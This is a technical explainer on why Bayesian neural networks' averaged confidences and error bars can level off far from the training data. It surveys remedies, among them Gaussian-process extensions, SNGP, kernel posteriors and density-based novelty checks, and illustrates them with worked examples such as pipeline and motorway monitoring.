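Kristiadi and colleagues prove that averaging over a Gaussian distribution of the weights keeps a two-class ReLU network's confidence below 1, however far the input moves. This is true even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. In that case the limit is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

where μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

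This guarantee can be almost empty. If ‖μ‖ is 1 and λ is 0.001, the upper limit differs from 1 by about 10⁻²². The actual limit is often lower, but it need not be anywhere near one half, because the raw output and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. If the output is roughly ad and the variance roughly bd² at a large distance d, the averaged probability tends to

sigmoid( a / √(πb/8) )

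For example, suppose the output equals d and the variance is 0.1d²:

| Distance d | Standard deviation of the output | Ordinary confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 99.995% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 32 | over 99.999% | 99.4% |

The averaged confidence levels off at about 99.4 per cent. An operator would see a nearly certain classification at d = 100, although the weight variance there is 10,000 times its value at d = 1. The limit would fall to 90 per cent only if the standard deviation were 0.73 times the output, and to 60 per cent only if it were 3.9 times the output.

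Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) remove this remaining overconfidence by adding infinitely many features to the network, which makes its variance grow faster than the square of the distance.

Results varied widely in their earlier experiments, which gave ten-class networks images of random noise scaled by a factor of 2,000. With uncertainty in the last layer only, a network trained on small photographs had an average confidence of 17 per cent on the noise. A network trained on handwritten digits had 99.9 per cent, higher than its 98.4 per cent on real digits. A Kronecker-factored approximation over all the layers lowered the digit network's confidence on the noise to 56 per cent, but it took 151 seconds to classify the photographs' test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version.

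These numbers depend on the prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising it lowers the confidence at every input, including familiar ones. They considered held-out familiar data inadequate for choosing the variance, so they also used noise images and looked for a value that gave high confidence on the familiar data and low confidence on the noise. With the chosen value, average confidence in a two-class version of the digit test fell from 100 to 67.5 per cent on scaled noise, but also from 99.9 to 79.4 per cent on real digits. Since the novel images were noise in both tuning and testing, the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of novel input, such as a sensor fault.

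### Sykacek's tests on sleep recordings

Researchers had noticed the weakness of averaged probabilities long before ReLU networks became common. In *Experiences with Bayesian Learning in a Real World Application*, Sykacek, Dorffner and colleagues trained networks to recognise sleep stages from ten measurements of brain activity and eye movement. They compared an ordinary network with 6 hidden units against a Bayesian one with 25, which averaged its probabilities over weights sampled from the posterior. Sampling avoided the Gaussian approximation and the linear expansion. They tested each network on each of five people in turn, after training it on the other four. Both networks were about 78 per cent accurate.

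They then tested the networks on 13 stretches of recording in which the sleeper was moving, which belong to no sleep stage. They set the confidence threshold to reject about 5 per cent of the normal test data. Over the five repetitions, the ordinary network rejected 4 of the 65 movement cases, or 6 per cent, so it hardly distinguished them from normal sleep. The Bayesian network rejected 20, or 31 per cent. This was a significant improvement, although some of it may have come from the larger network. But the Bayesian network still assigned a sleep stage to more than two-thirds of the movements.

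Sykacek and colleagues also found that the amount of moderation depended heavily on the direction in which an input moved away from the training data. This may be because the averaged probability in the limit formula depends on the ratio of the output to its standard deviation, which can vary greatly with direction.

In *Equivalent Error Bars For Neural Network Classifiers Trained By Bayesian Inference*, Sykacek examined the failure further and concluded that averaging is not a good way to get moderate probabilities in outlying regions. The alternative is to use the variance of the raw outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. Sykacek (1998) tested this variance against the averaged probability in *Outliers and Bayesian Inference*. Combining the two worked better on public data sets with artificial outliers. In a final experiment on real data, the combination was significantly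 better at rejecting outliers.

Combining the variance and the probability makes sense because each can flag inputs that the other misses. For example, only the variance flags the input at d = 100 in the table, while only the probability flags inputs far from the data in a classifier made of Gaussian bumps.

However, the two warnings mean different things. D'Angelo and Henning note that all the plausible networks may agree that an input could belong to any of several classes. Confidence is then low because the input is ambiguous, though it may still be of a familiar kind. If a system uses both scores, it should record which one triggered the alarm. With more than two classes, a useful score is the variance of the difference between the two largest raw outputs, because adding the same number to every output doesn't change the probabilities.

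### Ensembles and dropout

Engineers often estimate uncertainty without a Hessian. They compare the answers of perhaps five networks (a deep ensemble), or of repeated runs of one network with different units switched off (dropout).

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a result about both methods, and about other methods that draw several sets of weights. It covers four scores:

- the largest class probability
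- the class variance, which is how much each class's probability varies between the networks, averaged over the classes
- the predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks' probabilities, and is meant to isolate uncertainty about the weights.

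The theorem covers the case where one input increases without limit while the others stay fixed, much as if a single sensor had failed. For each network, the input eventually enters an outermost region where the network's outputs are linear. The theorem assumes that in this region every class's output has a non-zero slope with respect to every input. Each network's probabilities then settle at fixed values, and so do the four scores computed from them.

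The assumption can fail, for instance where a boundary between two classes runs parallel to an input axis. Ulmer and Cinà plotted an example with two inputs, and about 6 per cent of the points violated the assumption. The proof applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not cover categories such as a patient's blood group. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the proof extends to GELU units, a smooth approximation to ReLU units that is common in language models.

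Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect novel inputs, but the theorem proves only that the scores level off. As with error bars, detection depends on how high they are when they do. Suppose that far from the data, three of five networks are certain of class A and two are certain of class B. The averaged probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy and mutual information are both 97 per cent of their maximum for two classes. If all five networks are certain of class A, the entropy, class variance and mutual information are all zero, so the input looks familiar.

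How often this happens depends on how different the networks are. If each chose between two classes at random, all five would agree in one direction in 16. Networks trained on the same data often extend the same trend, so they should agree more often than that. In plots of a data set shaped like two interleaved half-moons, Ulmer and Cinà found large open areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. The areas were less apparent for an ensemble trained to keep its members different.

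The theorem does not cover the variance of the raw outputs, which can keep growing. Suppose five networks have raw outputs of 0.8d, 0.9d, d, 1.1d and 1.2d. Between d = 1 and d = 10, the standard deviation of their probabilities falls from 0.028 to 0.0001, because all five probabilities for the same class approach 1. The standard deviation of their raw outputs rises from 0.14 to 1.4. An engineer who already has an ensemble can therefore get a better score for distant inputs by measuring the spread of the networks' outputs before the softmax. This spread is worth plotting alongside the averaged confidence when applying the ray test to a classifier.

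### Novel inputs at ordinary distances

Pixel values and most sensor readings cannot go to infinity, so one could argue that none of this matters much in practice. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to inputs with a bounded range.

Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before an ordinary network was 99.9 per cent confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8 to 10 for two networks trained on small photographs, and 28 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, because some of their pixel values were above the maximum. When they were projected back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of them.

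The failure therefore also occurs within the range of valid images. But the projected images are unusual. With a factor of 28, about 96 per cent of their pixel values would be at the maximum, as in a badly overexposed photograph. A camera could produce similar images, so the test is relevant to sensor faults, but it reveals little about clear pictures of unfamiliar objects.

Ordinary confidence can also fail on clear pictures. Hein and colleagues gave images of house numbers to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

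Averaging over the weights may do little to help a classifier detect novel inputs. In a test by Kristiadi and colleagues, it lowered the average confidence on unfamiliar images of house numbers from 62.5 to 45.9 per cent, but it also lowered the confidence on familiar photographs. An ordinary network gave a random familiar image more confidence than a random house number 95.8 per cent of the time, and last-layer averaging raised this only to 96.4 per cent.

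One possible reason is that, in the probability formula, averaging has little effect until πv/8 is comparable with 1, which means a weight variance of about 2.5. In the earlier table, the variance reaches this value at d = 5, where the ordinary confidence is already 99.3 per cent. If novel images have smaller variances, their averaged probabilities will be almost the same as the ordinary ones.

Using the raw outputs avoids this loss of information, but their variance can still be too low. D'Angelo and Henning found that it was lower for pictures of clothing than for some of the digits the network had learned to recognise, even though the pictures were at an ordinary distance from the training data. They also report that Bayesian networks are often only marginally better at detecting novel inputs than networks that ignore uncertainty in the weights.

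The advantage may be larger when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on networks trained with at most 5,000 images of digits or small photographs. It introduced scores that average the network's raw outputs, rather than its probabilities, over the weights, and found that the Bayesian methods outperformed the corresponding ordinary ones. So few images leave more of the weights uncertain, which gives a Bayesian score more to detect. The benefit may not be the same for networks trained on millions of examples.

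## Changing the model so that its error bars keep widening

If a network fails the ray test, the engineer can change the model so that the weight variance is higher on novel inputs. An alarm on the weight variance can work even if the variance levels off, as long as it levels off at a high value. A ReLU classifier's confidence falls to an even split between the classes only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance.

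### Adding infinitely many features

Kristiadi and colleagues get this faster growth by adding a Gaussian process to an already trained network. They start with a one-dimensional input x and ReLU features max(0, x − c), whose kinks c are evenly spaced from zero outwards. Each feature has an independent random weight. Only features with kinks below x are active, and each adds (x − c)² times its weight's variance to the total variance.

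With a fixed number of features, all of them are eventually active and the variance grows as x². With infinitely many, the number of active features keeps growing too. If we make each weight's variance proportional to the spacing between the kinks, the total becomes an integral:

κ ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = κx³/3

The constant κ sets the rate of growth. A mirrored row of features covers negative inputs. For n inputs, the method averages the result over them:

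k(x) = (κ/3n) Σᵢ |xᵢ|³

An average works better here than a product, because a single unusual reading is then enough to add variance.

The next step is to shift and rescale the inputs so that the training data lie near zero, where k(x) is negligible. The data then carry almost no information about the added function, so its posterior is nearly the same as its prior, and we can simply add the two variances:

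new weight variance = g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x) + k(x)

The added function has mean zero, so the network's raw output stays the same. In a classifier, the raw output grows linearly with the distance d from the origin, while its standard deviation grows as d^1.5. The ratio of the output to its standard deviation therefore shrinks towards zero, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all C classes tend to 1/C along every line from the origin.

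We can see the effect in the earlier example, where the raw output equals d and the variance is 0.1d². The table gives the averaged confidence for two rates of growth.

| Distance d | No extension | Adding 0.01d³ | Adding d³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 92.3% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 96.6% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 82.1% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 62.3% | 51.3% |

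With slow growth, the confidence still climbs to about 97 per cent near d = 8 before it falls, so the guarantee is of little use for moderately distant inputs. Fast growth avoids this, but it raises the variance at d = 1 from 0.1 to 1.1. If the training data extend that far, the added variance is no longer negligible.

To make the variance grow sooner, Kristiadi and colleagues also place features on the activities of each hidden layer, with a separate rate for each layer. The whole extension needs no retraining, but each prediction takes one extra forward pass and one evaluation of the formula per layer.

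The extension does not help in a gap at the centre of the data. In the engine example, with idle at x = −2 and full load at x = 2, half load is at x = 0, where k(x) is zero. The input-layer formula also treats each reading separately, so it adds little for an impossible combination of readings that are each within range. Only the hidden-layer features could detect these cases.

### How well the extension detects novel images

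To create inputs far from the training data, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 2,000. When added to a Kronecker-factored approximation, the extension lowered average confidence on this noise from 64.5 to 29.9 per cent for a network trained on small photographs, and from 63.4 to 27.5 per cent for one trained on house numbers.

An even split between ten classes would give each one 10 per cent. The remaining gap probably comes from averaging over only ten random draws. When the variance is very large, each draw puts nearly all the probability on one random class, and the most common class in ten draws gets 27.5 per cent of them on average.

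Another test used novel images at ordinary distances, with last-layer averaging as the base method. The growth rates came either from familiar validation images alone or from those images plus scrambled, blurred copies that served as noise. The table shows the percentage of novel images accepted at a confidence threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Base method | Tuned on familiar images | Tuned with noise |
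|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | 23.3 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
| Digits | Clothing | 19.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Digits | Random noise | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs | House numbers | 24.8 | 25.1 | 23.3 |
| Photographs | Clothing | 34.7 | 34.5 | 16.4 |
| Photographs | Photographs of other objects | 58.2 | 58.2 | 54.7 |

The extension works very well on images that are obviously different from the training data, but it hardly helps with letters or with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Tuning with noise improves detection, but on familiar photographs it lowered average confidence from 93.4 to 85.9 per cent and raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single rate per layer cannot give high variance to novel images and low variance to nearby familiar ones.

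In regression, the extension may not be necessary for an alarm. On four standard data sets, Kristiadi and colleagues compared error bars on familiar inputs with error bars on random inputs scaled by 2,000. Without the extension, the last-layer error bars were already about 190 to 2,000 times wider on the distant inputs, so any sensible threshold would have caught those inputs with or without it. On house prices, for example, the error bars widened from 0.405 to 823 without the extension and from 0.407 to 2,504 with it.

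### Last layers that respond to distance

A Gaussian process with a stationary covariance has a high plateau, but comparing images pixel by pixel is rarely a good way to classify them. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), a method from 2020, therefore applies the process to the features h(x) in the network's last hidden layer. The covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is

exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

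The weight variance therefore rises to its prior value when h(x) is several length scales ℓ away from the features of every training input.

Like any last-layer method, this fails if the hidden layers map a novel input to the same features as a familiar one. Suppose a network estimates the flow through a valve from the pressures on either side. If the flow depends only on the difference between them, training may produce the single feature p₁ − p₂. A fault that adds 5 bar to both readings leaves this feature unchanged, so the network gives the faulty readings the same output and error bar as the healthy ones. The overlap between dogs and cats that Li and colleagues found is a milder form of the same problem.

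SNGP therefore restricts the hidden layers so that, for some positive constants a and b,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features far enough to cause a false alarm.

The restriction relies on residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most c times as much as the input, with c below 1, the layer's output changes by between 1 − c and 1 + c times as much as the input. To keep c small, the training procedure uses spectral normalization, which estimates the largest singular value of each weight matrix and scales the matrix down when that value exceeds a limit.

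The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten layers with c = 0.5, a is about 0.001 and b is about 58, so the distance between two inputs could shrink about a thousandfold or grow about 58-fold. The lower limit also cannot hold when the network has fewer features than there are numbers in each input. A small colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and a network that reduces it to 512 features must map some pairs of photographs arbitrarily close together, relative to their original distance.

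A network that preserves distances also can't discard variation that is irrelevant to its task. In the valve example, it would have to keep track of the overall pressure, so a harmless change in that pressure could trigger the alarm.

A related method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), scores an input by its distance from the centre of each class in feature space. During training, a penalty discourages features that respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. Kristiadi and colleagues quote results for a network trained on photographs. The penalty raised the chance of ranking a random house number as more novel than a random familiar image from 86.1 to 92.7 per cent, while accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent. These results cover only one pair of data sets, but they support the idea that distance-preserving features help detect novel inputs.

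An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large data sets, so SNGP approximates it with D random cosine features of h(x) and applies the last-layer Laplace approximation to their weights. This can lower the plateau. When h(x) is far from the data, the cosines take essentially random values, and the weight variance averages

(1 − γ/D) / α

where γ is the effective number of weights that the data determine. With 1,024 features and γ = 200, the plateau is 80 per cent of the prior variance. With γ = 1,000 it is only 2 per cent. An engineer can check for this by comparing γ with D before running the ray test.

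### Priors on functions

Williams and colleagues recommended deciding how uncertain the function should be, then finding a prior on the weights that matches. Newer methods do this numerically. The engineer chooses a Gaussian process as the prior and a set of inputs, called context points, at which to apply it. Some of these can lie outside the training data. If K is the process's covariance matrix at the context points, and the rows of Z are the network's output gradients there, then the Gauss-Newton Hessian becomes

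A = ZᵀK⁻¹Z + β Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ

The first term replaces αI and penalizes a change in the weights according to how implausible the resulting change in the function would be. If the rows of Z are linearly independent, the prior covariance at the context points is K, apart from the effect of any small αI added to make the matrix invertible.

That guarantee does not cover inputs far from every context point, and it holds only if the network is flexible enough. In the tanh example, the outputs at x = 3 and x = 30 are both almost exactly w₁ + w₂, so no prior on the weights can make the two outputs vary independently.

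The main difficulty is choosing the context points, since a grid that covers the input space is impossible with more than a few input dimensions. Park and Blei note that the variational version also has to approximate an intractable measure of the difference between two distributions over functions.

Weber and colleagues include a Laplace version in their software and plot its error bars for a tanh network trained on a sine wave. They use two priors, one periodic and one with a Matérn covariance, which is stationary and allows rougher functions than the Gaussian covariance. They report scores only for the ordinary Laplace versions, so the comparison is visual and does not measure detection. A periodic prior may also hide novel inputs, as it did in D'Angelo and Henning's experiment.

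### Density uncertainty layers

Park and Blei build the relation between variance and data density into every layer. They require the variance to be proportional to an energy, which is a negative log density up to a constant. For a layer that receives activities h, the energy is

E(h) = ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ is a covariance matrix fitted to the activities that the training data produce. The layer adds random noise to each of its outputs, with variance aE(h) + b, and training sets a and b separately for each output. This amounts to giving each layer its own linear-regression error bar.

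A single Gaussian misses a gap between two clusters, as in the engine example, but Park and Blei's two-layer network had wide error bars in an empty region around the origin. The hidden layer probably widened them by separating the clusters, as the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x) did for the engine.

For residual networks, Park and Blei prove that the variance of the output is at least a constant times the expected total energy of the layers. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded and that the units, like ReLU units, never magnify differences. The energy of the raw input grows with the square of its distance from the origin, so the error bar cannot level off. But the theorem gives no value for the constant. Quadratic growth is also no faster than in an ordinary ReLU network, so a classifier's confidence could still settle well above an even split.

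The network has to be trained from the start together with its energy models, and its predictions have to be averaged over several random passes. Evaluating the energy takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer. A version that uses a mixture of simpler Gaussians needs less computation, and Park and Blei found that performance hardly suffered when the number of Gaussians was about 1 per cent of the layer's width.

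On standard regression data sets and small photographs, they report more reliable uncertainty and better detection of novel inputs than popular variational methods and dropout. Those are fairly weak competitors, because their error bars are often narrow in the gaps between training data.

### Measuring extrapolation in the last layer

The next remedy keeps the ordinary last-layer error bar and changes one number in it. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* shows that this error bar already measures extrapolation. Write the features of a new input as a weighted combination of the training features plus a remainder e:

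h(x) = Σₙ νₙ h(xₙ) + e, with Σₙ νₙ = 1

The coefficients νₙ can be negative. Now choose them and e to minimize

Σₙ νₙ² + ρ‖e‖²

where ρ is the prior variance of a weight divided by the noise variance. The theorem states that this minimum equals the weight variance divided by the noise variance, provided the constant term has a flat prior. The cost is small when many training points share in reproducing the new features. It is larger when the coefficients have to be large, and larger again when no combination works and the remainder has to make up the difference.

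ρ acts as a penalty for leaving the flat surface that passes through all the training features. The training data barely constrain ρ, because their features lie on that surface by definition. In a small example with three training points, the evidence hardly changed with ρ near its best value, and the error bars were much too narrow between and beyond the points. The proposed method first trains all the layers by maximizing the evidence. One term in the evidence pushes the training features toward a lower-dimensional surface, so novel inputs can fall off it. The engineer then raises ρ until the predictions score best on separate validation data.

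The test problem had one input, two noisy outputs and a tanh network with 20 units per hidden layer. The score was the average log density of the targets under the model's predictions, so higher is better. Raising ρ improved the test score from −18.14 to −1.83 and hardly changed the training score (0.42 to 0.41). With features from an ordinary network, raising ρ improved the test score from −19.20 to −1.95, so nearly all the benefit came from changing ρ and not from the special training. Mean-field variational inference scored −2.30.

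This remedy takes little compute because it searches over a single number. But the validation data must include inputs unlike the training data, or they will not constrain ρ either. A larger ρ helps only with inputs whose features leave the surface. In the tanh example, the three training points already span the only feature, so raising the prior variance without limit lifts the plateau of the weight variance only from 0.0119 to 0.0120. Tanh features are also bounded, so even when the remedy works, it raises the plateau but does not produce unlimited growth.

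### Keeping only the undetermined directions

A large network usually has many combinations of weights that the training data do not determine. The kernel posterior keeps the full prior variance for these combinations and gives zero variance to all the others. "Kernel" here means the set of weight changes that leave the linearized network's output unchanged at every training input. The weight variance becomes

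(‖g(x)‖² − ‖Ug(x)‖²) / α

where the rows of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the output gradients of the training data. The score is therefore the squared length of the part of g(x) that no combination of training gradients can reproduce, divided by α. At a training input it is zero.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, compare the kernel version with the ordinary Laplace covariance. In a direction where the data's part of the Hessian has eigenvalue λ, the ordinary variance is 1/(λ + α). The kernel version gives 1/α if λ is zero and 0 otherwise, which is the limit of the ordinary variance as the noise shrinks to zero. They trace the idea to local ensembles, a method from 2019 for detecting extrapolation.

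Because any non-zero λ counts as fully determined, a thousand similar records have no more effect than one. The score therefore resembles an estimate of the training data's support, not its density. Like the ordinary weight variance, it handles isolated points badly, but the problem is more extreme here because one faulty record left in the training data reduces the score at that point to zero.

In practice the engineer can keep only the k steepest directions and treat the rest as undetermined. Even this takes a lot of memory. For a network with 200 million weights, each direction takes up 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Miani and colleagues reduce the memory by sketching, which compresses each direction into a much shorter vector while nearly preserving lengths. They run a form of the Lanczos algorithm that holds only three full vectors at a time, compress each new direction as it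 appears, and make the compressed directions perpendicular at the end. They prove that compressing the directions before making them perpendicular introduces only a small error.

The sketching error matters most for familiar inputs, where the score is a small difference between two large numbers. If sketching changes the length of Ug(x) by up to 2 per cent of the length of g(x), the score can be wrong by about 4 per cent of ‖g(x)‖². An error of that size can hide smaller differences between the scores of different inputs.

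### Detection results for the kernel posterior

Miani and colleagues compared their score with a low-rank Laplace approximation that used the same amount of memory. The table gives the chance that a random novel image is ranked above a random familiar one, which would be 50 per cent with guessing.

| Network size and training images | Novel images | Kernel posterior | Low-rank Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
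| 15,000 weights, digits | Clothing | 26% | 27% |
| 40,000 weights, clothing | Digits | 94% | 80% |
| 200,000 weights, photographs | House numbers | 76% | 67% |
| 200,000 weights, photographs | Photographs of other objects | 54% | 54% |
| 4 million weights, faces | Food | 95% | 93% |

The kernel posterior usually did as well or better, probably because compression let it keep more directions in the same memory. But 76 per cent is modest for telling photographs of animals and vehicles from house numbers. The 26 per cent in the first row is much worse than guessing because the score usually ranked clothing as more familiar than the digits the network had learned. A deep ensemble reached 94 per cent on that test. In tests on a 200-million-weight network with some classes of object left out of training, results ranged from 37 per cent for odometers to 83 per cent for volcanoes.

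The ranking can reverse because the score still depends on the length of g(x). If novel images produce shorter gradients than familiar ones, they can get lower scores even when a larger fraction of each gradient is new. The published results do not include gradient lengths, so this is only a possible explanation.

For the same reason, the variance of the kernel posterior still levels off wherever its upper bound does. That bound is ‖g(x)‖²/α, the same as for the ordinary weight variance. In a ReLU network, the variance can keep growing.

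The plateau may still be easier to detect, because the score at familiar inputs can be very close to zero. This requires that the training data leave some weight directions undetermined, and that those directions affect the output at novel inputs. The tanh example has three training points and two weights, so the data determine both directions and the kernel score is zero everywhere, including at x = 10. If we remove only the steepest direction, the score is tanh²(x), which is already 0.58 at the training input x = 1 and levels off at 1, leaving little room for an alarm threshold between familiar and novel inputs.

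### Where the rate of widening comes from

All these remedies require the designer to choose something, such as a growth rate, a length scale, a prior covariance or a penalty. One can object that an error bar that widens at a chosen rate only reflects the designer's assumption and gives no information about the function being predicted.

In their regression tests, Kristiadi and colleagues also added their extension to a sparse Gaussian process, an approximation that summarizes the data with a few representative points, and set κ to 0.001. On the inputs scaled by 2,000, the average error bars were 1,974 for house prices, 1,932 for concrete strength, 1,931 for energy use and 1,956 for wine quality. The widths were almost the same for these four unrelated problems because the formula for k(x) gives a width of about 2,000 regardless of the data.

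The search for ρ showed that data from familiar conditions cannot supply the missing information. Tuning on noise images or unusual validation data does use evidence, but only about those kinds of novelty.

Some assumption is unavoidable outside the support of the training distribution, because more data from the same process can't show how wrong the network is likely to be there. An unmodified network also has an assumption built in, though nobody chose it deliberately. In the tanh model, for example, it is that the function levels off. A reviewer can at least question and test an explicit growth rate.

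This reply is convincing for an alarm but not for a prediction interval. An interval of ±1,974 for a distant house price does not estimate the likely error. An alarm is less sensitive to how fast the error bars widen. Where the cubic term dominates, a thousandfold change in κ moves the alarm's boundary by a factor of ten. The engineer can therefore decide how far from the data to trust the network and choose κ to put the boundary there. At the input layer, k(x) does not depend on the network's weights, so this amounts to designing a separate check on the input.

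## Adding a separate check on the input

A separate check compares each new input with the training inputs and ignores the network's output. Bishop set out the standard procedure in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*:

1. Fit a density model p̂(x) to the training inputs, leaving out the targets.
2. Score each new input by its negative log density, −ln p̂(x).
3. Treat the input as novel if the score exceeds a threshold.

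The justification comes from the training objective. Hodge and Austin (2004), in a survey of outlier detection, reproduce Bishop's formula for the squared error on a very large training set. Apart from noise, it is

∫ [y(x) − h(x)]² p(x) dx

where y(x) is the network's output and h(x) is the average target at x. The density multiplies the squared mismatch, so where p(x) is low the output can be far from h(x) at almost no cost. If the weight variance were always inversely proportional to the density, this score and the error bar would rank inputs in the same order. That relation often fails, so a separate check can catch inputs that the error bar misses.

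### Oil, water and gas in one pipe

Bishop demonstrated the procedure on pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together from offshore platforms. According to *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), sending the mixture ashore avoids the expense of separating it at sea. But the operator then needs an accurate measure of the oil content to manage the reservoir and determine how much oil is transferred between owners.

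The instrument sends gamma rays of two energies through the pipe along several lines and measures how much gets through. Oil, water and gas absorb the rays differently, but the readings also depend on how the three are arranged inside the pipe. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* reports that networks could determine both the arrangement and the fraction of each substance with high accuracy, without needing an uncertain physical model of the flow.

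*Archive of the 3 Phase Oil Data* preserves Markus Svensén's 1996 description of a public data set that simulates this task. The set has 1,000 training records of 12 measurements each. The flow is layered, ring-shaped or evenly mixed. Within each arrangement, only the fractions of oil and water can vary independently, because gas makes up the rest. The records therefore lie on roughly two-dimensional sheets in 12-dimensional space.

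If the flow had an arrangement missing from the training data, every reading could be in its usual range while the input as a whole fell outside all the sheets. The network would still output an oil fraction, but a density model that followed the sheets closely would give the input a very low density. Simulated records don't include detector drift, so good results on them would be only weak evidence that the check would detect faults in a real pipeline.

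### Why the density score keeps rising

We can compare the two scores on the tanh example, whose training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. A Gaussian fitted to those inputs has mean 0 and variance 2/3, so the density score is 0.72 + 0.75x².

| x | Weight variance | Total error bar | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0033 | 0.115 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.0083 | 0.135 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.0118 | 0.148 | 7.47 |
| 10 | 0.0119 | 0.148 | 75.7 |
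| 100 | 0.0119 | 0.148 | 7,501 |

Any density threshold between 1.5 and 75 accepts all three training inputs and flags x = 10. A threshold on the weight variance must fall in the narrow interval between 0.0083 and 0.0119 to do the same.

The error bar depends on x only through the output gradient, which levels off, whereas the density model uses x directly. A density must integrate to one, so the region where it is at least c has a volume of at most 1/c. A density check with any positive threshold therefore accepts only a finite volume of input space.

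How fast the score rises is an assumption, as with the modified error bars. The score grows with the square of the distance under a Gaussian, but could grow only logarithmically under a density with heavier tails.

Calculating the logarithm of the density directly is safer than computing the density first, because in this example standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the density to exactly zero beyond about x = 32. A mixture model may then divide zero by zero.

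### Choosing the density model

*Distributed Machine Learning in Materials that Couple Sensing, Actuation, Computation and Communication* (2016) gives formulas for two common choices. One fits a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ and scores a new input z by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance is twice the Gaussian's negative log density, apart from an additive constant. It takes correlations into account. Suppose two pressure sensors have a correlation of 0.9, and we measure both in standard deviations from their means. The reading (2, 2) scores 4.2, but (2, −2) scores 80, although each sensor is equally far from its mean in both cases.

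A single Gaussian cannot represent the engine's two clusters. If the records scatter around −2 at idle and 2 at full load, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the negative log density is 1.6 at half load and 2.1 at full load, so half load counts as more familiar even though it has no records. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each cluster, gives 21.9 at half load and 0.4 at full load.

The other choice is a kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate, which places a small bump K on each of the N training inputs:

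p̂(z) = (1/Nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((z − xᵢ)/h)

The engineer chooses the width h by cross-validation. If h is too small, the check flags familiar inputs that fall between training points. If h is too large, the check misses novel inputs that fall in real gaps in the training data. The estimate needs no assumption about the number of clusters, but the system has to store the whole training set and evaluate one bump per training point for each input.

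A Gaussian mixture needs far fewer bumps, and cross-validation can also set their number. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, instead grew the mixture during training. Their method adds a Gaussian when a training example lies too far from all existing ones, and later uses the same distance limit to flag novel inputs. They used it to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

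### Range limits and distances

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest training value of each sensor and flags any reading outside that range. It cannot detect an impossible combination of ordinary readings, but it is easy to test and its alarms are easy to explain. It will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, because a new reading from the same source as N training readings falls outside their range with probability 2/(N + 1). With 12 sensors and 1,000 training records, this causes false alarms on up to 2.4 per cent of inputs. Adding a margin around each range reduces the false alarms.

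A nearest-neighbour check measures the distance r from a new input to the k-th nearest of the N training inputs. A simple density estimate is k/N divided by the volume of a ball of radius r. In d dimensions, the negative log of this estimate is d ln r plus a constant, so ranking inputs from smallest to largest r ranks them from highest to lowest estimated density.

The choice of k matters when a single faulty record is left in the training data. With k = 1, a new input close to that record gets a tiny distance and passes. With k = 5, the input would need four more training inputs nearby to pass, and there are none. This avoids the weakness that Williams and colleagues found in error bars near isolated points, provided the threshold isn't set from the faulty record's own score.

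Chen, Boyle and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying Motorway Incidents by Novelty Detection*, used a smaller set of reference points to watch for accidents. Traffic accidents are too rare and too badly recorded to train a classifier on, but data on normal traffic are plentiful. A 29-kilometre stretch of the M25 motorway around London produced 1,820 measurements a minute. Their distance check works as follows:

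1. Rescale flow, speed and occupancy so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Choose the number of clusters, for example four, and assign the data points to clusters at random.
3. Compute the mean of each cluster, move every point to the cluster with the nearest mean, and repeat until no point moves.
4. Divide a new input's distance to each cluster mean by the average distance of that cluster's own points, and take the smallest result as the score.
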